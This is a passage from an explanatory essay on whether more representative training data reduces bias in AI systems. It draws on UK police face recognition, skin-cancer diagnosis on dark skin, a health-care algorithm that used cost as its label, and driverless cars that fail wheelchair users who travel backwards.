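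The police could also reduce the bias without new data. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and greatly reduced it by raising the threshold for a match. The share of searches that produced a possible match then fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained of too few leads, and the chiefs reversed the change the following month. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data regulator, says in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it learned of the bias only in late November 2025.

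Some of the lost matches were probably correct, so the higher threshold made investigations harder. Better training data could reduce this problem. If a model separates different people's faces more clearly, police can set a threshold that excludes most false matches and keeps more of the true ones. This is the best argument for adding darker-skinned faces to the training data of a system that police already use, but it depends on police choosing the safer threshold.

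### Bias tests and the spread of live cameras

The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, describes a replacement algorithm for database searches as "without bias" and says forces can adopt it from 2027. A year earlier the department had claimed only that the algorithm had "no statistically significant bias". That is a weaker claim, because a test can miss a real difference if it includes too few people.

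In the same announcement, the government promises a specific law on police face recognition, compulsory independent testing for bias and a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. It also mentions £11 million to triple the number of vans with live cameras, which check every passing face against a watchlist. New safeguards and evidence of fairness are thus part of the government's case for using face recognition more widely.

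SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that police also plan to put fixed cameras in the West End and Soho after a six-month trial in Croydon, south London. More than 470,000 people passed the Croydon cameras and police made 173 arrests, or roughly one for every 2,700 people. The Home Office says that those arrested included suspects wanted for rape and kidnap, and that crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the previous year. A before-and-after comparison of one area cannot show that the cameras caused the fall.

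Bias tests played a more direct part in Essex, a county east of London. Jennings (2026) describes in the Essex Police *Equality impact assessment* how the force asked for independent bias tests when choosing its live face recognition software. The supplier, Corsight, pointed to American government tests in which its product had some of the smallest differences in false matches between groups. By February 2026 the force had scanned 2,586,230 faces, received 350 positive alerts and four false ones, and made 120 arrests.

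Researchers at the University of Cambridge then reported on a test in which 188 actors, some of them on a watchlist, walked past the Essex cameras. Wilding and Booth write in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the software correctly identified about half of those on the list. It was significantly more likely to identify Black participants correctly than other participants. It also misidentified six people, four of whom were Black, although Black people made up a quarter of the sample. If everyone had faced the same risk of misidentification, there would be about a 4% chance that four or more of the six were Black. This suggests that Black people faced a higher risk, but six errors are too few to estimate a rate.

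Essex Police paused its facial recognition cameras. By the time the pause became public in March 2026, the force had revised its procedures, sought a software update and said it was ready to resume. The National Physical Laboratory had separately tested the same product and found no statistically significant differences between groups at the threshold Essex uses, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*.

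The software correctly identified Black faces most often, reversing the pattern in Gender Shades. Wilding and Booth mention excessive training on Black faces as a possible cause, though nobody has confirmed it. The greater accuracy worked against Black people on the watchlist, who were more likely than white people on it to be caught when they walked past the van.

This is Xiang's dilemma in practice, since data that reduces misidentification can also extend surveillance. Equal accuracy across groups would not make the software's effects equal, because they also depend on who is on the watchlist. Dulhanty and Wong point out that African Americans and Hispanics are over-represented in American mugshot databases, partly because of biased policing, so better recognition would affect them more.

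In a hypothetical town of 10,000 Black and 90,000 white residents, 300 people from each group are on the police watchlist. If everyone passes the cameras and the software recognises half of those on the list, police stop 1.5% of the Black residents and 0.17% of the white ones. If better data raises recognition to 90% for both groups, police stop 2.7% and 0.3%. The gap between the groups' stop rates widens from 1.3 to 2.4 percentage points, even though the software recognises both groups equally well and makes no false matches. Whether the extra stops are a harm depends on why those people are on the list. Finding a suspected rapist may protect Black residents as much as anyone, but finding people who were listed because of biased policing compounds the original injustice.

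British experience also gives some evidence on whether errors restrain the police, which neither Xiang nor the critics measured. In Essex, a finding of bias led police to stop using the cameras, at least for a while, so correcting the software can remove an obstacle to wider use. Searches of the national database suggest that errors restrained police much less there. Wilding and Boffey report that forces ran more than half a million face searches on it between 2018 and 2024, even though Home Office tests in 2022 had found more false positives for women and uneven performance across racial groups.

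### Hassein's case against inclusion and the wrongful arrests

Before Gender Shades appeared, Nabil Hassein, a software developer and organiser in Brooklyn, opposed making face recognition work better on Black faces. In *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition*, Hassein (2017) sympathises with Black programmers whose own software cannot detect them and supports the fight against biased code in the abstract, but objects because of who will use the improved systems. Hassein wants to abolish police and prisons, and regards automatic identification by state cameras as far more important than any other use of the technology. Police in Baltimore had already used face recognition to identify participants in the uprising after the death of Freddie Gray, a Black man fatally injured in police custody.

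Hassein expects that mainly oppressors of Black people will control large-scale face recognition for the foreseeable future. More diverse datasets would not change this, in Hassein's view, just as hiring Black officers has not ended police brutality. Hassein therefore sees no reason for Black people to help the software recognise them, and thinks its failures may even give them "some temporary advantages" by partly hiding them from the state. Hassein would rather forbid police to use such unreliable software, develop ways to fool it, and have oppressed communities build technology for their own benefit.

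The usual reply to Hassein is that errors lead to wrongful arrests. Hassein hopes that recognition errors will partly conceal people, but they do so only when the software misses a person, not when it confuses that person with somebody else. In the British database, a search with a Black woman's picture is unusually likely to bring up someone unconnected to the crime.

According to a University at Buffalo article (2024), false matches have led to wrongful charges against people of colour in the United States, including murder charges. Wilding and Booth report that software in Britain mistook one man of South Asian heritage for another, and officers arrested him over a burglary 100 miles away, in a place he had never visited. Shaun Thompson, who campaigns against knife crime in London, had to prove his identity during a 30-minute detention after live cameras misidentified him.

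These cases weaken Hassein's hope of concealment but not the argument for a ban, which would have prevented the same arrests without anyone collecting more faces. The choice between a ban and more representative data depends on whether a ban is achievable. Where it is, closing the error gap may deprive campaigners of one of their most persuasive arguments.

The British government is expanding police face recognition, so refusing better software there would leave Black women exposed to false matches without preventing any searches. Correcting the database software is therefore worthwhile even to someone who would prefer to abolish it. The case for making live cameras more accurate is weaker. Essex recorded only four false alerts among more than two and a half million faces, so greater accuracy would mainly help police find more of the people on their watchlist.

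### Synthetic faces and faces given with consent

Developers who want varied faces can generate them by computer instead of photographing people. Whitney and Norman doubt that this solves the problem. One of them used a commercial tool to create faces for an evaluation of recognition software and asked for race to vary at random. The tool returned mostly white men and women, and it lacked variations for Asian people, Middle Eastern people and Black women. Microsoft's FaceSynthetics contains 100,000 artificial people, but its designers derived them from 511 scans of real faces, including only 30 of Black men. Varying the hair, clothes and expressions on those 30 faces produces many artificial Black men without much of the variety found among real ones.

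Whitney and Norman call the risk "diversity-washing", meaning that a dataset appears to answer criticism about representation but does so only superficially. They also worry about consent. The US Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, has ordered companies that collected data deceptively to delete the models they trained on it. If a company generates new faces from old photographs and trains a model on the new faces, investigators may struggle to trace the model back to the people in the photographs.

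Asking people is slower, but it has become more practical. In November 2025 Xiang's team at Sony published FHIBE, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark, which contains about 10,000 photographs of nearly 2,000 people from 81 countries and territories. The participants agreed to this use of their pictures, were paid, described their own characteristics and can withdraw. Withdrawal has little effect for older datasets. Microsoft removed MS-Celeb-1M, its collection of ten million photographs of celebrities, from its website in June 2019, but copies still circulate. The largest of the collections that Hong and colleagues used came partly from it.

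FHIBE is a benchmark, so it can show that a model works badly for a group, but it doesn't contain enough data to train a better one. By 2015, Google had trained a face recognition system on 200 million photographs of eight million people. Nobody has shown that a company could collect that many faces with the care Sony took over 2,000 people, and a company that tried would be tempted to recruit where people would accept the least money.

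A good score on an ethical benchmark could also help sell a surveillance system. Raji and colleagues argue that an audit can justify halting a product but can never by itself justify deploying one, because it measures how well the product performs a task, not whether anyone should perform it. The people in Sony's photographs could refuse to take part, but the 470,000 people who passed the cameras in Croydon could avoid them only by taking another route.

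## Health care: missing patients and misleading labels

Patients generally want a diagnostic tool to recognise what is wrong with them, so greater accuracy is easier to defend in a clinic than on a police watchlist. In one influential study of skin disease, adding images of an under-represented group reduced the errors. In another, on who receives extra care, the data already included thousands of Black patients, but the software still underestimated how ill they were because its labels were misleading.

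### Skin cancer on dark skin

Until 2022, no public test set for skin-disease software included biopsy-proven cancers on dark skin. Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), in *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, built one from a decade of photographs taken at Stanford's clinics. It contains 656 images of biopsied lesions: 208 on light skin, 241 on medium and 207 on dark. The researchers matched the light and dark groups by age, sex and, where possible, exact diagnosis.

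They classified skin on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I to VI and describes how skin reacts to sunlight. The review *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* (2026) points out that the scale wasn't designed to measure skin tone in general, and that later comparisons have raised doubts about its reliability for fairness tests.

Daneshjou and colleagues tested three models using AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen cancer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless lesion. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

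| Model | Original test | Light skin | Dark skin | Light skin after fine-tuning | Dark skin after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.64 | 0.55 | not possible | not possible |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

DeepDerm did no better than guessing on dark skin. At its usual threshold, it flagged 34 of 49 cancers on light skin but only 11 of 48 on dark skin.

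The researchers then fine-tuned DeepDerm and HAM 10000 on 60% of the new images and tested them on held-out images, over 20 random splits. They could not retrain ModelDerm because they could reach it only through a website. Each round used about 390 training images, of which roughly 124 showed dark skin. That was enough to turn gaps of 0.11 and 0.15 in favour of light skin into gaps of 0.02 and 0.03 in favour of dark skin. Accuracy did not fall for light-skinned patients.

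The team had also tried three training methods meant to make DeepDerm perform more evenly without new images, but none narrowed the gap. This fits Bergman and colleagues' earlier warning that giving existing records more weight cannot add variety that a dataset lacks.

Fine-tuning brought DeepDerm's scores for dark skin level with those for light skin, but both were still far below the 0.88 it had achieved on its original test. The training and test images also came from the same clinics, so some of the improvement may have come from the models learning what Stanford's photographs look like. This may apply especially to HAM 10000, which had previously been trained only on images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifier for examining skin.

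### Missing diseases as well as missing skin tones

The matching was also imperfect. Common diagnoses accounted for 42 of the 49 cancers on light skin but 16 of the 48 on dark skin. When Daneshjou and colleagues excluded the uncommon diseases, ModelDerm's gap disappeared (0.68 on light skin, 0.70 on dark), though the other two models still did worse on dark skin. Unfamiliar diseases therefore probably caused some of the original difference.

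Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025) pursued this explanation in *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, testing a Google model on 2,500 previously unseen Stanford cases. The right diagnosis was among the model's top three for 74% of cases photographed by clinicians and 71% of those photographed by patients. Errors were associated with certain types of skin condition and not with age, sex or skin type. Retraining with extra examples of rarer conditions raised top-three accuracy to about 85%. However, only 63 cases came from patients recorded as having one of the two darkest skin types, too few to rule out a problem for them.

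In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two causes. They tested a model trained on images of skin cancers and other growths. Its accuracy, averaged across categories, fell from 0.62 on eight familiar categories to 0.21 on seven that were mostly conditions it had not been trained on, such as infections and inflammation. Guessing would score about 0.13 and 0.14 respectively, so little of the model's skill carried over.

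To measure the effect of skin tone, Kunwor and colleagues used Daneshjou's images and compared each model's accuracy on the skin-tone groups where it did best and worst. Across four models the difference ranged from 0.10 to 0.18, but the worst group varied, and for the cancer-trained model it was the lightest-skinned. Each group had only 55 to 77 test images, so the best and worst scores would differ somewhat by chance alone. They call this part of the study underpowered. The study shows that unfamiliar diseases can greatly reduce accuracy, but it doesn't show that skin tone has little effect.

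Pooled results still point to a skin-tone gap, with AUC 0.07 lower on darker skin, according to *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* (2025). *Artificial intelligence vs. dermoscopy for malignancy risk stratification of pigmented skin lesions* (2026) reports that the main models still rely heavily on a few public archives with few images of dark skin.

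These archives also contain few images of the conditions common in ordinary clinics in poorer places, such as eczema, scabies and fungal infections. Adding thousands of photographs of melanoma on dark skin would make an archive more representative of people but not of their illnesses. Kunwor and colleagues found that ten labelled examples per category could be enough to adapt a model already trained on a wide range of skin images, but the model trained on cancer images barely benefited. With so few examples needed, a single clinic could adapt the broadly trained model.

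Consent is a weaker point in this work. Patients in the study by Rikhye and colleagues gave written consent for research use of their records as part of Stanford's general authorisation for treatment. Someone who needs a doctor is in a poor position to negotiate such a form, and Xiang sees the same weakness in privacy law.

### Who decides that a lesion is harmless

Daneshjou's images were useful partly because a biopsy had confirmed each diagnosis. Many developers instead ask dermatologists to label photographs by eye. Three dermatologists who did this for the new images detected, by majority vote, 39 of the 42 common cancers on light skin but only 10 of the 16 on dark skin. Daneshjou and colleagues suggest that redness is harder to photograph on dark skin and that teaching materials show too little of it.

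A large collection of dark-skin photographs labelled this way would teach a model to repeat the dermatologists' mistakes. A photograph labelled "harmless" would be more likely to show a cancer the doctors missed if the skin was dark than if it was light. Who labels the data also matters outside medicine, for instance when fluent speakers transcribe people who stutter.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

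Misleading labels did much more damage in the second study. American health systems offer some patients with complex illnesses a care-management programme with dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to find the patients likely to need them most. Such tools score about 200 million people a year, according to industry estimates.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The software used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's medical costs for the following year. The hospital treated a high prediction as a sign of great need. It automatically identified the top 3% of patients for the programme and asked doctors to consider others in the top 45%.

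The cost predictions were accurate for both groups. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, average costs the following year were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But at the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Writing E for an average among people with the same score:

E(cost | score, Black) ≈ E(cost | score, white)

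E(illness | score, Black) > E(illness | score, white)

An auditor who checked only the first line would have passed the software as fair.

The two lines differ because equally ill people did not receive equal care. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had lower costs for outpatient specialists and inpatient surgery but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. All of the patients were insured, but insurance does not provide transport, childcare or time off work. Relations with doctors also matter. In a trial cited by Obermeyer and colleagues, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a white doctor.

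In a simplified example, a white patient and a Black patient have the same illnesses. The white patient sees specialists regularly, and the year's care costs $10,000. The Black patient finds it harder to get to the clinic and goes less often, so the year's care costs $8,200. With cost as the label, the dataset records their equal needs as unequal. From many such records, the software learns to associate few specialist visits with low costs, and it gives low scores to people with that history. It can do this without any data on race.

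Suppose the programme accepts anyone with a predicted cost above $9,000. If the software was trained on few records from patients like the Black patient, its prediction will be rough, perhaps anywhere from $6,000 to $10,400, and the patient will sometimes get in by luck. With many more records of the same kind, the prediction will settle close to $8,200 and the patient will never get in.

In the formula from Rolf and colleagues, extra records reduce a group's error as measured against the label. The formula does not include the gap between the label and what it stands for, even in the constant c, so more records cannot shrink that gap. The same is true of arrest records used to predict crime and the life insurers' mortality tables. The care-management software is a good example of oppression in Young's structural sense.

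### What changing the label did

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated how many Black patients the software was passing over by simulating a fairer selection. They replaced the healthiest white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase measures the disparity, but it doesn't show what a working repair would achieve, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which software can only predict.

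To find a practical fix, the researchers trained three new models on the same hospital's data, using the same method but a different label for each. The table shows the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Label | Black share of the group | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
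| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from cost to illness nearly doubled the Black share of the selected group without adding any patients to the data. The selected group also accounted for less of the total spending. A hospital that mainly wants to save money could therefore have a reason to keep the cost label, and more representative data would not settle a disagreement about the programme's purpose.

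Doctors corrected little of the bias, though they made most of the final decisions about whom to enrol. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing the same number of people by predicted illness would have raised that share to 29.2%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3.7 million patients, and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it kept the same patients and inputs but replaced the label with one that combined health and cost. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. When the study appeared, the manufacturer and the researchers were working on a better label for a future version of the product.

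*Advancing health equity in proactive health management* (2026) reports that researchers still often measure health by spending or by how often people use services. It also describes a misleading measure of kidney function. British doctors used to adjust their estimates according to ethnicity, which could change whether Black patients qualified for specialist care or a transplant.

### Whether the label means the same thing for each group

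The skin and cost studies suggest that, before collecting more data, developers can check whether people with the same condition receive the same label, on average, regardless of group. Biopsy results come close to meeting this standard because a biopsy examines tissue directly. Health care costs fall short of it, differing by an average of $1,801 a year between equally sick patients from different groups. If a label meets the standard, more records from a scarce group can help make the model more accurate for its members. Otherwise, developers need a different label, or new records that measure the condition properly.

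*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that reviewers ask a similar question of studies that make higher-stakes claims, such as those about particular groups or use in clinics. It also points to a less obvious failure, in which untested patients are recorded as not having the disease. This matters for the repair described above, because a count of chronic conditions includes only diagnosed ones. If Black patients are less likely to be diagnosed, the improved label still understates their illness, though by less than a label based on cost does.

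Patients can sometimes supply a better label. Adebamowo and colleagues cite research in which a model learned from knee X-rays to predict the pain patients reported, rather than the severity grade a radiologist would give. Its measure of severity accounted for much more of the racial disparity in pain than the standard grades did. Changing the label in this way gave more weight to what patients say, whereas Bennett and Keyes feared that diagnostic AI would give it less.

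A model's inputs can also be misleading. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (2026) reports that pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen, are not equally accurate across racial groups. The same reading can therefore reflect different states of health, and adding more readings to a dataset does not change this.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) describes AEquity, a tool meant to automate the choice between collecting more data and changing the label. It trains a small network on a sample of each group's records and estimates how hard the group's data is to learn. If that difficulty differs greatly between groups with the same label, AEquity suggests changing the label. Otherwise it indicates whose records to collect next. On the hospital data that Obermeyer's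 team used, a sample of 1,024 patients was enough to show that cost was a poor label and chronic conditions a better one.

They also used the tool to guide the choice of new chest X-rays, which narrowed the accuracy gaps between Black and white patients by 29% to 96.5%, depending on the finding. For partial lung collapse, AUC for Black patients rose from 0.64 to 0.69. For consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills the lung's air spaces, the smaller gap benefited neither group, because accuracy fell for both, from 0.65 to 0.61 for Black patients. AEquity also cannot show whether a label is true. It measures only how similar the groups look under that label, so a label that missed the same illness in everyone could still score well.

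Even when a label is sound, scarce data may not be the cause of a gap between groups. Vethman, Bouwman and Veenman (2025), in *Can Improved Data Representation Support AI for Health Equity?*, trained models to predict heart disease from a large Dutch health study, varying each group's share of the training data while keeping the total size constant. Predictions for people over 50 improved as their share rose to about half, then levelled off. The gaps between men and women, and between people with and without higher education, stayed about the same whatever the mix, so more balanced data would probably not have closed them.

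These checks also require data. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare cost with illness only because the hospital held diagnoses, laboratory results and patients' self-reported race. The Dutch study included so few people with an immigration background that Vethman and colleagues could not measure whether the models worked worse for them. This is a form of health data poverty, and the lack of data also makes its effects hard to detect. Someone has to collect enough records to test a model on such a group before anyone can know whether adding more to the training data would help.

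## Wheelchair users and driverless cars: when more examples do not remove the error

Even a large, accurately labelled dataset about a group can fail members who are unlike the rest. A widely retold example comes from Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University in Toronto. In 2015 she tested models for guiding driverless cars through intersections, using a scenario based on a friend who propels her wheelchair backwards, effectively but erratically. Treviranus recounts in *We Count*, a talk from the pandemic years, that every model would have sent the car through the intersection and into her friend.

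The developers told her to come back when their models were more mature and had been trained on more data about people in wheelchairs at intersections. When she did, the models had been trained on a great deal of it, and they chose to run her friend over "with greater confidence". According to her, the models had learned from the data that people in wheelchairs move forwards.

### How much of the test is documented

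Treviranus does not name the models, give their confidence scores or explain how she presented the scenario. *Data Representativeness in Accessibility Datasets* (Kamikubo, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes the test as a simulation and cites a 2018 blog post by Treviranus, so the retest took place in or before 2018. The models had also matured in other ways between the two tests, so the extra data may not be the only reason their confidence rose.

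In an earlier article, *Start your machine learning engines and race to the edge!*, Treviranus (2017) describes a friend called Adam, who pushes his wheelchair backwards with his feet because of cerebral palsy. He moves faster than most pedestrians and cranes his neck to see behind him. At crossings, he risks well-meaning strangers seizing the chair and pushing him back onto the pavement. Treviranus predicts that machines will misunderstand him too. She mentions no test in the article, although she later dated the first one to 2015. The friend in the talk is a woman, so Treviranus may have two such friends or may have changed details to protect one.

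DREDF, an American disability-rights organisation, adds in its retelling that the system failed to recognise the friend as a person, which is a different fault from the one in the talk. Correcting it requires recognising more kinds of bodies and wheelchairs, whereas a car that detects her but expects her to roll away needs to predict movement better. *Toward Fairness in AI for People with Disabilities* (Guo, Kamar and colleagues, 2019), a position paper that sets out hypotheses for others to test, lists both faults as risks for wheelchair users and people with unusual posture. It compares them to the crash in which an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle. Deitz (2023), in *Outlier bias*, also reports that driverless cars and delivery robots have failed to "see" wheelchair riders.

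Treviranus's story is best treated as an illustration because it includes no error rate and the software she first tested is more than a decade old.

### Why more data can strengthen a wrong prediction

A driverless car has to detect the people near the road, predict where they will go and decide whether to brake. Suppose it predicts where a wheelchair user will go from the way the wheelchair faces. Someone who travels backwards waits to cross with her back to the road, so the car predicts that she will move away from the road.

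The training data at first contains ten wheelchair users, all moving forwards. A simple estimate of the chance that the next one will move backwards adds one imaginary person moving each way, so that nothing counts as impossible. The result is 1 in 12, or about 8%. The developers then expand the data to 1,000 wheelchair users, one of whom moves backwards, and the estimate falls to 2 in 1,002, or about 0.2%. If the car brakes whenever the chance of someone entering its path is above 1%, the first estimate would make it brake for a wheelchair user who might back into its path, but the second would not.

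The second estimate is more accurate for wheelchair users in general but more dangerous for her, because the car treats her as a typical wheelchair user when she is a rare exception. Making the dataset proportional does not help, since people like her really are one in a thousand. Pictures that protect most wheelchair users from being run over, as in the earlier hypothetical example, could therefore make a few of them less safe.

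Such cases are common among disabled people. Guo and colleagues point to the "long tail" of uncommon disabilities, which can also occur together. A person's movement may also change from hour to hour because of fatigue or the timing of medication.

Treviranus pictures human needs as a starburst on a chart, with about 80% of them crowded into the central 20% of the space and the rest scattered across the remaining 80%. She takes these proportions from the 80/20 rule of thumb, not from a survey. If they were exact, the centre would be 16 times as dense as the edge, so a model would have far more examples resembling a person at the centre than one at the edge. She argues that the only thing disabled people have in common in data is their distance from the average. An audit that compares disabled with non-disabled people could therefore hide high error rates at the edge.

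Some unusual records never reach the model. Treviranus explains that developers routinely "clean" data by deleting records that look like mistakes, which can include records of extreme differences between people. If a developer mistakes a wheelchair moving the "wrong" way for a sensor fault and deletes the record, recruiting the wheelchair user has not made the training data more representative.

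### How far extra records can reduce the error

The formula from Rolf and colleagues makes it possible to work out how much extra records might achieve:

group error ≈ a / g^p + b / n^q + c

As before, g counts the group's records, n counts all records, and c is a floor that extra records cannot lower. For an illustration, let a = 3, p = ½, b = 0 and c = 0.10. Setting b to zero means that other groups' records do not help, as when a developer trains a separate model for each group. The formula becomes:

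error = 3/√g + 0.10

| Records from the group | Error |
|---|---|
| 100 | 40% |
| 900 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 13% |
| 1,000,000 | 10.3% |

Increasing the number of records from 100 to 10,000 cuts the error by 27 percentage points. The next 990,000 records cut it by only 2.7 points, and no number of records can bring it below 10%.

Suppose that the 10,000 records come from wheelchair users and that 1% show people travelling backwards. If this subgroup follows the same curve and gains nothing from the other records, its error with 100 records is 40%, while the error for wheelchair users as a whole is still about 13%. Reducing the subgroup's error to 13% would take 10,000 records of backward travel. A developer would need a million records to get that many by sampling wheelchair users in proportion, but far fewer by seeking out people who travel backwards.

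Even this may be optimistic, because Rolf and colleagues fitted their formula only to groups above a minimum size, which ranged from 50 to 2,500 records depending on the dataset. The formula is therefore of little use for a way of moving that appears in the data only once.

Real datasets rarely show as clear a floor as this example. Rolf and colleagues estimated floors for two groups in each of five datasets. Eight of the ten were close to zero, though some of these estimates were very uncertain. But very slow improvement can have much the same effect as a floor. For skin lesions in patients aged 55 and over, the fitted value of p was 0.20, which means that halving the error would take 32 times as many records. A developer with a limited budget might never be able to collect that many.

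### What sets the floor and what lowers it

Rolf and colleagues analyse a simple model in which the error floor is the variation that the inputs cannot explain. In the driving example, two wheelchair users may look identical at the kerb, although one is about to roll forwards and the other backwards. More photographs of people waiting at kerbs will not distinguish them. A record of how each chair moved over the previous few seconds might, so a new kind of input could lower the floor.

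When the inputs do contain the necessary information, it matters whose records developers add. Alloula and colleagues found that a subgroup's share of the training data matters most when the model encodes members of that subgroup differently from other people with the same label. A model probably encodes a person entering the road backwards quite differently from someone entering it forwards. If the finding carries over to driving, footage of backward travel would help much more than extra footage of typical wheelchair users.

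Being rare in a dataset does not by itself mean that a group should be the one whose records are added. Alloula and colleagues used chest X-ray data in which patients with support devices made up less than 20% of the original training images, yet increasing their share during fine-tuning did not reduce the model's errors on them. The researchers also proved that when developers retrain only a model's final layer, the mix of data matters little if the model encodes two subgroups almost identically.

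Another approach is to train the model to minimise the error for whichever group has the highest error, rather than the average error. Rolf and colleagues tried this on two image datasets, where it reduced group errors more than giving extra weight to scarce records did, and sometimes reduced the overall error too. But the developer has to define the groups first, and is unlikely to define one for people who travel backwards until somebody points them out.

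Treviranus has experimented with what she calls the "lawnmower of justice", which cuts the top off the distribution so that typical people lose the advantage of numbers and the model has to learn from the edges. She reports that systems built to give weight to the edges cope better with change and unexpected events, but she gives no figures and says the model is at a very early stage. Cutting data also has a drawback whenever b is above zero, because typical people's records then help the model with everyone else.

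Developers can also change the braking rule without collecting new data. If the car in the example braked at a 0.1% chance of collision instead of 1%, it would stop for the woman travelling backwards. It would also stop for about a thousand wheelchair users moving away from the road for every one entering it. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad a needless stop is compared with a death, which can't be determined from a dataset.

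Personalisation avoids the problem of averages by fitting a model to one person. Guo and colleagues note that researchers can train personalised speech recognisers for people with unusual accents, including deaf people. This suits a phone that the same person uses every day. A car may encounter a pedestrian once, for a few seconds. It could adapt to her only by identifying her or by receiving a signal from something she carries, so she would have to give up her anonymity to cross the street safely.

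### Who is missing from disability data

Finding the people a model fails requires detailed data about disabled people, and such data is scarce. Kamikubo and colleagues reviewed the documentation of 190 accessibility datasets, which are collected from disabled people or older adults. The datasets date from 1984 to 2021 and include speech from people with Parkinson's disease, photographs taken by blind people and eye-tracking records from autistic people.

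| Characteristic | Share of datasets reporting it | What those datasets contained |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 46.8% | 48.3% included someone aged 65 or over; 6.7% included someone aged 85 or over |
| Gender | 54.2% | On average, 60.1% men and boys, 39.9% women and girls |
| Race or ethnicity | 4.7% | Mostly "White" and "Black"; too few datasets to compare |

More than a third of the datasets reported none of these characteristics. Only nine reported race or ethnicity, eight from American institutions and one from Britain. The other 181 did not report the information a developer would need to check whether, for example, a model trained on blind people's photographs worked as well for Black contributors as for white ones.

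Representation also varied by disability, which the overall figures do not show. Women and girls supplied 50.2% of the data in the average dataset on vision, but 33.1% in those on autism and 27.9% in those on developmental disabilities. Older adults were common in datasets on cognitive disabilities such as dementia, but scarce in those on autism and learning disabilities.

Autism is an example of how hard it can be to define a proportional dataset. One widely cited ratio is four males diagnosed for every female, which would make women and girls 20% of diagnosed autistic people. By that standard, 33.1% is more than their share. But the ratio reflects whom doctors diagnose, and doctors have tended to miss autism in girls. Working out how far the datasets under-represent women and girls would require an estimate of the sex ratio that does not depend on diagnosis.

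The datasets are also small. Those that reported age had an average of 67 disabled or older contributors each. Small samples are an unreliable guide to whose data to collect next, as Rolf and colleagues found when they used 5,000 book reviews to plan a larger collection. On average, their method reduced the error for the worse-served genre more than proportional or equal sampling did. But across ten different samples, the share it recommended for one genre in a collection of 40,000 reviews ranged from almost nothing to 82%.

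The review covers research datasets but not the private ones behind many commercial products, which may have different gaps. Kamikubo and colleagues warn that making datasets more representative "may perpetuate injustice" by extending existing systems of oppression, and they recommend asking disabled contributors about their concerns.

### Why rare people are easier to identify

Recording more about each contributor would expose gaps in the data, but it would also make anonymous contributors easier to identify. Suppose a city of a million people has 10,000 wheelchair users, ten of whom travel backwards. A video of one of those ten at a crossing narrows the search to ten people, even if the developer has removed her name and blurred her face. Adding her sex and decade of birth could well leave only her. The same two facts about a pedestrian who walks would leave tens of thousands of people.

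The usual protection is to make records less specific, for example by giving age ranges instead of exact ages. Of the 89 accessibility datasets with information on age, only seven grouped it into ranges, while 36% reported it person by person. Less specific records protect people by making them look alike, but they can also lack information a model needs. A developer could hide how the woman in the video moves, but that would remove the information she was included to provide.

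Treviranus also says that people who have to request special treatment "barter" their privacy for the service. Including more people who travel backwards would give the model more examples to learn from and make each person harder to single out. But if only ten such people live in the city, even including all of them would leave each one easy to identify.

### What Canada's standard asks for beyond proportional data

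Canada's national standard on AI and disability, *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Accessibility Standards Canada, December 2025), uses the term "statistical discrimination" for the harm that reasoning from averages does to people far from the average. It defines this as a harm that proportional representation in data cannot fix. Treviranus chaired the committee that wrote the standard, so it is not independent support for her view, although the committee also included people from industry, government and disability organisations. The standard is voluntary, and organisations can adopt all or part of it, according to the agency's announcement, *Canada releases world’s first standard on accessible and equitable AI*.

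The standard still requires better data. Organisations must prevent disabled people from being under-represented or misrepresented in training data, make their systems perform comparably for disabled people and report results for this group separately. They must also judge whether each dataset suits each task. For example, a set of face scans from 100,000 people, more than 90% of them non-disabled, would be suitable for helping flight attendants check passport photographs, provided staff could identify people themselves without delay. It would be unsuitable for controlling the entrance to a building if nobody oversaw the system and there was no other way in.

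Because some people will remain outliers whatever the data contains, the standard adds protections that do not depend on accuracy:

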